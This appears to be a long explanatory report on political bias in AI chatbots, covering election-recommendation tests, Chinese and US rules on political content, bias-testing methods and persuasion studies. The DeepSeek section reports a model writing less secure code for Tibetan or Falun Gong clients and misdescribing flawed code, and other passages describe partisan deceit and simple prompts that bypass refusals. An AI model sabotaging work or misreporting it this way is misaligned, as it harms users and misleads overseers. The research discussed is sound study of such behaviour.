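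In another October test, Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly recommended Republicans, IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports. Web search is the likely cause. Without it, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), and with it, Grok relied partly on conservative sources. But the researchers also saw extra hidden instructions in some requests, so they could not rule out the prompt as a cause. The test used the version of Grok for developers. Grok's consumer app refused the same question, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) notes. A third-party copy of a Grok prompt from elifuzz includes an instruction not to "blatantly endorse political groups or parties", which would explain such a refusal if the app used it.

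### Chatbots built for one side

xAI at least claims neutrality. Gab and Truth Social, two conservative social networks, offer chatbots meant as alternatives to liberal ones. In late 2025, Brookings compared Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. The researchers gave each chatbot the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked every question three times in new conversations, used the most frequent answer, and repeated the request up to five times if a chatbot refused.

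Arya's answers matched its branding. It was the most conservative of the seven on both scales of the Political Compass, and on Pew's quiz it fell into the group furthest to the right, "faith and flag conservative". When asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them.

But Arya's three answers differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". The results use its most frequent answer to each question, which hides much of this variation, and a user who asked once could get a different opinion. Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning, but a forceful system prompt could produce the same quiz answers.

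Grok's results depended on the quiz. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test by Rozado, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Such quizzes reduce politics to a few forced choices, and Brookings accepts that they can't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. The mixed results are consistent with the New York Times test, in which Grok's answers moved in both directions.

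Truth Search scored on the left in both quizzes. It runs on Perplexity, a general AI search service, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had fine-tuned its answers. The adaptation seems to be in its choice of sources. It cited the same handful of conservative outlets for every question, often using articles that had little to do with the subject. When asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited one article about public broadcasting and others about Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party.

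## Meeting government rules on political content in China and the United States

A company may have to change its training text, fine-tuning and filters to obey government rules on political content. China has had such rules for public chatbots since 2023, and the United States has had them since 2025 for the models that federal agencies buy.

### What China requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover any company that offers AI-generated text, pictures, audio or video to the public in China. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

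Providers must "adhere to the core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy. They must also keep out content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many other countries restrict too.

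The Measures do not list the answers a chatbot must give, but their ban on damaging the national image has no exception for true statements. An accurate account of a failed childcare scheme could therefore break it in principle. Developers must also improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The Measures do not specify whether these aims or the political ones take priority if they conflict.

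A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can require the provider to explain where the training data came from and how people labelled it. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and a provider that commits a crime can be held criminally liable. If a foreign service breaks the rules, regulators can have it blocked.

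### From filtering text to final tests

China's cybersecurity standards committee set pass marks in a technical document in February 2024, since the Measures contain none. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. The figures here come from the 2024 document.

A developer starts by sampling each source of training text, and must not use a source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 posts from a parents' forum, and the checkers decide that 60 of them damage the national image by ridiculing the government over childcare. That is 6%, so the developer can't use any of the forum, including the 940 harmless posts. The remaining text will contain fewer complaints about childcare, and probably a larger share of official articles about it.

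The developer then filters the remaining text with lists of banned keywords, automatic classifiers and human checks. Finally, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

The rules also apply to fine-tuning and preference training. Under the Measures, developers must write clear instructions for data labellers, train the labellers and check samples of their work. If labellers follow instructions to mark down answers that criticise the party, the model learns to avoid such answers.

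Before release, the developer tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5%.

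A model that refused every political question would fail this last test, so the developer has to teach it what to say about the political system as well as when to refuse. This comes closer to imposing a party line than a list of banned subjects would.

After release, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the model (for example, by further training), and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service to break the law, and report them.

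Developers can meet many of these requirements with a filter outside the model that blocks certain questions or answers. A filter leaves the model unchanged, whereas training can have side effects on other subjects. The difference matters most for models that people can download, because the download includes the effects of training but not the filter. A programmer in Ohio who runs a downloaded Chinese model gets whatever its developer trained into it, even though the Measures do not apply there.

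### DeepSeek's code for clients in Tibet

The American security company CrowdStrike may have found such a side effect in DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly, so no outside filter could have affected the answers.

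The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks, such as handling payments or connecting to a database, and varied the system prompt. The plain version described the model as "a helpful assistant that generates code", and other versions added a client, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An LLM judge scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person also scored, the judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

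With the plain prompt, 19% of the answers had severe flaws. When the client was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment code for a Tibetan financial institution with passwords or similar secrets written into it. Its answer described the code as following PayPal's best practices, but the code wasn't even valid PHP, the language requested.

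DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. In its written reasoning, it sometimes called the group sensitive, planned the code in detail, and then replied only that it could not help. This is good evidence that the refusals come from the model's training.

The evidence on insecure code is weaker. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the normal rate is also based on 250 answers and all the answers are independent, chance would produce a rise this large about 1.5% of the time. One or two of the 120 altered prompts would then show such a rise even if the wording had no effect. This calculation is rough, because the five attempts at a task are not independent. CrowdStrike reports statistically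 significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but it does not give their rates or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst result, because the report has no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other clients in Tibet. The report also doesn't show how much of the rise came from "industrial control system" and how much from "Tibet". CrowdStrike sells protection against security threats, so it gains from the discovery of a new one. That is a reason to want the full results, but it doesn't justify dismissing those CrowdStrike published.

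CrowdStrike guesses that training for political loyalty taught DeepSeek's model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association then harmed its work on tasks unrelated to politics, such as writing code. It suggests that this might be a case of emergent misalignment, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone's code.

But CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training and admits it lacks the information to identify the cause. The term "emergent misalignment" also fits only loosely, because models with it misbehave on all sorts of questions, whereas DeepSeek-R1 wrote fairly secure code unless the prompt contained a particular phrase.

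Several other explanations are possible:

- The association could come from pretraining, since much of the web's text about Tibet and the Uyghurs concerns conflict and repression.
- The model may write simpler code for clients it takes to be small or poor.
- Training to refuse could interfere with the work, if the model spends its reasoning on whether to help and gives less attention to security.

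The prompts included groups "run by the Islamic State", which could help separate these explanations. If the code for those groups was just as bad, the cause is more likely to be a general reluctance to help disreputable clients than loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike did not publish how often that code was flawed.

CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. This suggests that the fault can pass from one model to another through text, but checking this would require measuring how often the original Llama shows the same fault with the same phrases. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one base model, one to refuse politically sensitive requests and the other to refuse equally many harmless ones, and compare their code.

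Despite this uncertainty, Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, cited the research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party will use "any tool at its disposal" against American security, according to Uren. CrowdStrike's own explanation was that the behavior was an unintended result of training.

### The American order on "woke AI"

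*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

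The neutrality principle only forbids developers from encoding partisan judgments intentionally, so a slant that a model picked up from web text would not break it. It also allows judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. A vendor can meet this part of the rule by disclosing its system prompt or other documents, so an openly partisan model might comply where one with a hidden lean would not. Grok's instructions of July 2025 would be an interesting case, because xAI published its prompts but left out a line that it later blamed for the antisemitic posts.

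In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every vendor to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can ask about system prompts, content filters and tests with pairs of political prompts. For example, a model might be asked for the best case for free childcare and the best case against it, so that the agency can compare the answers.

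OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It exempted national security systems and advised agencies not to demand a model's weights. Its version of the neutrality principle omitted the words "such as DEI".

### What happened to the rules in 2026

Turning these principles into contracts proved difficult. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft in March. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored the reference to DEI and required "commercial efforts" to make a model neutral. It also let the government test models with its own benchmarks without disclosing them.

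In May the Department of Energy adopted a stricter standard for many of its contracts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) forbids a model to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The contractor must test for bias, recheck compliance every year and correct any problems at its own expense. If it fails, the department can withhold payment. The clause includes accidental slants, which the president's order does not cover. Read literally, it also conflicts with truth-seeking, since a model that says vaccines do not cause autism disfavours a viewpoint.

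Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA's second draft, in June, dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" neutrality instead of making an effort to achieve it. The draft also listed the ways a developer could introduce a slant, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts.

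Contractors objected that nobody can promise a model is neutral, least of all a company that resells someone else's model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition as saying its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Graham and colleagues' country-music model supports this objection, since a company could introduce a similar slant without knowing it.

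GSA largely conceded in its final clause. The clause took effect on 19 October and covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. The president's order remains in force, and formal rulemaking on the clause is still to come.

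### Neutrality, or another line?

The administration argues that taxpayers should not pay for a model with a hidden political agenda. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because, according to the White House, its training put diversity ahead of accuracy. It also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. A buyer may reasonably ask for a neutral tool, and several studies have found that chatbots' answers to survey questions are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

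Vice President JD Vance took the argument beyond purchasing in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes Vance saying that the makers of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are very secular and progressive. Vance said that without accountability to the public, they would "embed their worldview into every search, every chat". PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) notes that the speech came weeks after the Republicans' heavy midterm losses, while Vance was considering a run for president.

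Vance's example was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. The news report gives no details of the incident. Even if it happened as described, the reason could have been concern about privacy or misidentifying people rather than progressive politics. Developers' views are also just one possible source of a slant, alongside web text, raters and the wording of the question. Musk is an odd exception, given xAI's changes to Grok's instructions.

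Vance called biased chatbots a threat to free speech. But the constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, and a law regulating what private companies' chatbots may say about politics would face a challenge under that right. Vance did not propose such a law in the remarks quoted.

Critics argue that the order sets a political line of its own. It names no right-wing dogma, and its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. If a model accurately summarises research on unconscious bias, one official could judge the summary truthful and another could judge it ideological.

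They also worry that the final clause is vague. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks an administration could still use the clause to press vendors, but with less room than the drafts gave it.

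The critics are right about the order's text, which treats one side's ideas as the problem. Their case against the October clause is weaker, because it names no ideology and calls for accuracy. But if officials keep their test questions secret, vendors can only guess what they want, and the safest course is to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes. A company that sells the same model to everyone might then change it for all its customers.

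### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules require | Core socialist values, and no content that harms the state or its image | Truthful answers and no hidden partisan judgments |
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| Checks before use | Security assessment and filing for influential services, with set pass marks | Vendors' documents, plus bias tests if an agency wants them |
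| Checks afterwards | Official inspections, user complaints and a duty to report illegal content | Government tests and user complaints |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspension and possible criminal liability | Withheld payment, loss of the contract and some of the cost of removing the model |

China's rules protect a particular political system from criticism, while the American rules are at least written to stop a model from taking sides. An American company that ignores the rules can lose its federal customers and still sell to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company can lose the right to offer its service at all.

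Both countries' rules share a weakness, because they use terms as broad as "national image" and "ideological content" and let officials decide what violates them. China's pass marks make compliance easier to measure, but they measure agreement with the officials' judgement. American vendors have more freedom in how they comply but are less sure what will pass.

A company that serves both markets may have to tell US agencies what it did to meet China's rules. OMB lets agencies ask whether a vendor has modified a model to comply with another government's regulations, and whether any of the model's training took place abroad. A vendor that had trained its model to pass China's refusal tests would have to disclose that if asked, even if it had since added a system prompt instructing the model to answer freely.

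## Testing whether a model takes sides

When an American agency checks a vendor's claim of neutrality, the result can depend on which test it chooses. Brookings found that Gab's chatbot Arya was the most conservative of seven on the Political Compass quiz. But when the Washington Post asked Arya for short answers to political questions in June 2026, half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. A quiz and a written answer measure different things, though Gab may also have changed Arya between the two tests.

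### Political quizzes

Quizzes are easy to run and make models easy to compare. They can detect a large change, such as the one Rozado's training produced in RightWingGPT. But few users ask a chatbot to pick from fixed options.

Rewording the instructions slightly can also change the score. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the quiz to four small open models, using ten wordings of the request to choose an answer. The wording strongly affected the economic scores, while settings such as temperature made little difference.

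The researchers then fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, four with political text and four without. Both kinds changed the scores about equally often. Llama 3's social score changed significantly after training on each of the four non-political datasets, but on only three of the four political ones. Reading mathematical formulae doesn't change a person's politics, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that the quiz measures a model's political views at all.

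This is another reason to compare a partisan model with more than the original. The problem matters less when researchers trained both a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy and the two moved in opposite directions, as in Chen and colleagues' work with GPT-3.5.

An overall score can also hide strong positions that cancel out. A model that scores −8 on guns and +8 on immigration has the same average as one that scores 0 on both. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues found that this happens often. They had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions, then compared the responses with those of real legislators, justices and voters. Most models looked moderate overall, but the same model could be further left than strong Democrats on one issue and further right than strong Republicans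 on another. A tester therefore needs to publish a score for each issue.

A model's responses to abstract statements may also be a poor guide to its concrete decisions. Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models leaned centre-left on a questionnaire, but that the lean disappeared when they voted on real Swiss referenda. Grok voted no on at least 83% of the referenda, whatever the proposal's political direction. Votes also varied with language, and a Mistral model approved 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh.

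### Forcing a choice between candidates

Forcing a model to choose can reveal a preference that would not show if it described both sides. On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the instruction that followed the question: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

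Both models could search the web, and Convovo asked about each race three times. 林 took these counts from Convovo's public data, and the smaller numbers were worked out by subtraction.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported figures, 97% Democrats for GPT and 92% Republicans for Grok, cover only the answers that named a Democratic or Republican candidate. As shares of all answers, they fall to 75% and 66%. That is still lopsided, and local opinion doesn't explain it. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

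However, a forced choice can't measure how strong a preference is. A model that very slightly favors the Democrat in every race will pick 479 Democrats, the same number as a model that strongly favors them.

The question also gave the models no information about the voter, so they had to choose by their own criteria. A test during Japan's lower house election in February 2026 avoided this problem by describing voters to five models. According to Stanford APARC, changing a voter's policy positions moved the models' choice of party by 50 to 98 percentage points, and changing demographic details moved it by no more than 7. So a model that recommends Democrats to an unknown voter might still recommend a Republican to a conservative one.

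Web search probably explains much of the gap between Grok and GPT. Spektrum's *GPT für Demokraten, Grok für Republikaner* attributes their political leans to the models' choice of sources and subjects. IBTimes UK reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and on outlets with OpenAI content deals. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the lack of search may not be the only cause of the refusals.

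Grok does not always use conservative sources, either. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced the sources five models used to answer questions about the Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times. When pressed for a recommendation, Grok may have used voter guides because they recommend candidates.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested the developer interface, and that ChatGPT itself refuses to tell users how to vote. Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the refusals in the consumer apps and produced largely the same picks, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). Tests through the developer interface also miss the effect of memory, which tilted ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit.

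### Analysing what models write

People more often ask a chatbot to write something than to pick a candidate. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write speeches, opinion pieces, social media posts and other texts before Sweden's September election. They combined 107 proposals, mostly from voting advice sites, with 77 writing tasks. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, making 148,302 requests across the six models.

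An LLM judge gave each text +2 if it contained only arguments for the proposal, +1 if it was mostly in favour, 0 if it was balanced, and −1 or −2 if it was mostly or entirely against. The model's position on a proposal was the average over the neutral versions of the tasks. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position was

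(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also scored much higher on support for making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against −0.03 for the others), and higher on support for harsher punishment.

Chalmers University of Technology (2026), which led the study, announced the results under the headline *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*. All six models, including Grok, were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

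The method makes a result in the middle likely. The voting advice sites code each party's position on a proposal as +2, +1, −1 or −2, with no zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal and be closest to whichever party held the mildest positions, even if it had nothing else in common with that party. GPT comes close to this, since on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were balanced.

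The models also tended to support whatever was proposed. One "neutral" task was an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already asks for arguments in favour. No model argued mainly against any proposal in most of its neutral texts. The five models that favoured a third legal gender also favoured repealing the existing law on gender recognition, with an average score of +0.79, although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. So the scores partly measure how readily a model goes along with the wording. The differences between Grok and the others are more reliable, because all six models received the same wording. Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking the judge against human readers.

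GPT picked Democrats almost every time in Convovo's test and mostly wrote balanced texts in the Swedish one. The two studies used different versions of GPT, in different countries and languages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the test method. But the results are compatible, because a model that describes both sides fairly when allowed to can still pick the same side every time it has to choose.

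The Washington Post's test falls between these two. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the rest.

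The 30-word limit probably made answers more one-sided, since it left little room for a second argument. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way, and OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. But every model had the same limit, and Gemini still gave both sides. Vetto's test, which used long conversations and had no such limit, ranked Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same order, with GPT-5.5 the least neutral.

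### Matched requests from both sides

American agencies can also ask vendors about tests that use pairs of political prompts, one from each side. For example, a tester could ask a model for persuasive essays on both sides of five subjects, including free childcare, and have a judge score each essay from 0 to 10 for how well it makes its case.

| Subject | Essay for the left | Essay for the right | Gap |
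|---|---|---|---|
| Free childcare | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Income tax | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Prison sentences | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Immigration | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| Rent control | 3 | 8 | −5 |

The average gap is 4/5, or +0.8, which looks like a slight lean to the left. Without the plus and minus signs, the average is 16/5, or 3.2, so the model often treats the two sides very differently. If a pair passes when its gap is at most 1 point, the model is even-handed on two of the five pairs, or 40%. With a limit of 4 points, it would be even-handed on 60%. A company that publishes only the share of pairs that pass should therefore state the limit it used.

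This method catches unequal effort, such as a polished essay for one side and a grudging one full of disclaimers for the other. It misses what a model does when nobody asks it to take a side. A party's chatbot could write excellent essays for both sides on request and still slip the party's view into an ordinary answer about childcare costs. The two requests also have to be equally reasonable, because a fair model will look biased if one asks for a mainstream position and the other for an extreme one.

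Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 subjects. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed on 95% of the pairs and itself on 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Using Claude as the judge might favour Anthropic's models, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored higher than both. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Anthropic's aim that Claude should treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Matched requests measure something close to this aim, which differs from presenting both sides in a 30-word answer.

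OpenAI's test, from October 2025, varies the tone of the questions as well as the side they favor. It has about 500 questions on 100 subjects, worded on each subject from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge looks for five faults: stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's language, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions led to the least neutral answers.

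OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in 200 were political, for example, 0.01% of all answers would be 2% of the political ones.

### Asking users of both parties

For all of these tests, someone has to decide what counts as left, right or balanced. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth let the public decide. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the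 models of seven of the eight companies.

Agreement between political opponents is the best evidence such a survey can offer, since a Democrat has little reason to imagine a left-leaning slant. The ratings also went against the companies' branding. People rated xAI's models as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant. Hall, one of the researchers, reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that people rated Grok the most left-wing of all in a later round, which used models released by the late summer of 2025.

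When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and better, and trusted them more. Schaul adds that people preferred neutral answers to ones that matched their own party. But Hall warns that people can see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. A survey of this size is also too expensive to repeat for every new model, and Hall does not think AI can yet predict users' ratings accurately.

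### A definition of neutrality, and a case where one side is wrong

Ratings from both sides can also define neutrality. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) defines an answer on a controversial subject as neutral if the same percentage of people on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. To apply it, a developer surveys both sides about several possible answers and picks the one with the highest approval that both sides reach.

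Under maximum equal approval, an answer may persuade people as long as both sides accept it as fair. Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind. A model trained to leave voting intentions unchanged would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone.

The definition is harder to apply when one side has the facts wrong. Suppose the government's supporters believe its free childcare scheme has shortened waiting lists, but the official count shows they grew from 40,000 children to 55,000. A developer surveys both sides about three answers and gets the results below, which are invented for this example.

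| Answer to "Has the scheme shortened waiting lists?" | Supporters who find it fair | Opponents who find it fair |
|---|---|---|
| No, they grew from 40,000 to 55,000. | 30% | 90% |
| The two sides disagree about this. | 60% | 60% |
| No, they grew to 55,000, partly because free places attracted more applicants. | 50% | 50% |

Maximum equal approval selects the second answer, which hides a known fact. The third is accurate and explains what the supporters have in mind, but it loses by 10 points. Stray's survey asks people whether an answer includes their perspective fairly, not whether they agree with it, so more supporters might well accept the third answer, which could change the outcome. But the definition doesn't guarantee this, and a party can lower an accurate answer's score by teaching its supporters to find the facts unfair.

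The obvious fix is to check accuracy first and compare approval only among the answers that pass. This seems compatible with Stray's view, since he offers the definition as a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge", and an official count is more specific knowledge. People would then argue about who checks the facts, but for a waiting list that question is much easier to settle than whether the state should pay for childcare at all.

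The same objection applies to the tests that count arguments for each side. When Schaul asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, Gemini was the only model that offered an argument in favour, and the test counted this as balance. The Decoder points out that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

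Accuracy therefore needs its own score. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) uses separate criteria for accuracy and for how a model handles false or disputed claims in a user's question. Combined scores are less useful. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many answers took a side.

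### Testing for vices as well as slant

A low slant score is not evidence that a model is honest or civil, so testers have to check for partisan vices directly.

A tester can also use matched requests to detect hostility, by changing the target instead of the position. The tester might ask for a joke about a politician from each party, or a description of each party's typical voter, and compare how harsh the answers are. Aldahoul and colleagues mention earlier research that did this with limericks. The "We are" and "They are" sentences from Hu and colleagues would show whether the contempt extends to opponents in general. Some requests should come from an angry user, because a chatbot that is polite by default may still join in when a supporter insults the other side.

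To detect deceit, a tester needs questions whose true answers hurt the party. Suppose the childcare chatbot gets 100 factual questions whose true answers suit its party and 100 whose true answers embarrass the party. It gets 4 wrong in the first set and 19 in the second. The difference suggests a partisan bias, but the chatbot might not know the embarrassing facts. If the original model, without the party's training or instructions, answers most of those 19 questions correctly, ignorance is a poor explanation for the chatbot's errors.

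The test also has to cover subjects that the party never mentioned. Graham and colleagues' breadth measure does this for political positions, but a tester should add practical tasks such as medical advice and programming. No political question would have revealed the insecure code that CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek's model. The tester should also give the same practical tasks to a copy trained on equally narrow but non-political text.

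Serious faults may also be too rare for a short test to find. If a chatbot endorses violence in one answer out of 1,000, a 100-question test has about a 10% chance of catching it (1 − 0.999^100). For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3,000 questions, roughly a hundred times as many as the Washington Post asked each model.

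## What partisan answers do to users and to polarisation

Testing a chatbot for political bias doesn't show how its answers affect the people who read them. A slanted model might change its users' opinions, make them dislike their political opponents more, or leave society as a whole more divided. Researchers have run many experiments on opinions and far fewer on dislike. Claims about the effect on society as a whole are mostly forecasts.

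### Conversations that change opinions

A chatbot can shift political preferences even if nobody has told it to persuade. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues recruited 935 American voters while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump, and had 695 of them discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges each. All three models favoured Biden. The voters showed their preference before and after the conversation by dividing 100 points between the candidates. Of those who started out neutral, 24% moved towards Biden, and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less firm in their support. Biden's supporters hardly changed. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

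The conversations persuaded people without dividing them, because Trump's supporters moved towards Biden's supporters, who stayed where they were. The researchers could not tell which feature of the conversations caused the shift, and they measured it immediately afterwards.

Models built to be partisan have a similar effect. Potter and colleagues describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues with a far-left and a far-right model, each of which moved people's decisions on unfamiliar subjects towards its own side. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that explicitly biased chatbots often do this by changing how they frame a topic. Aldahoul and colleagues measured models' positions issue by issue and also randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy with one of the models. The voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards that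 model's position on average, and those who followed the news or cared about politics were no more resistant than others.

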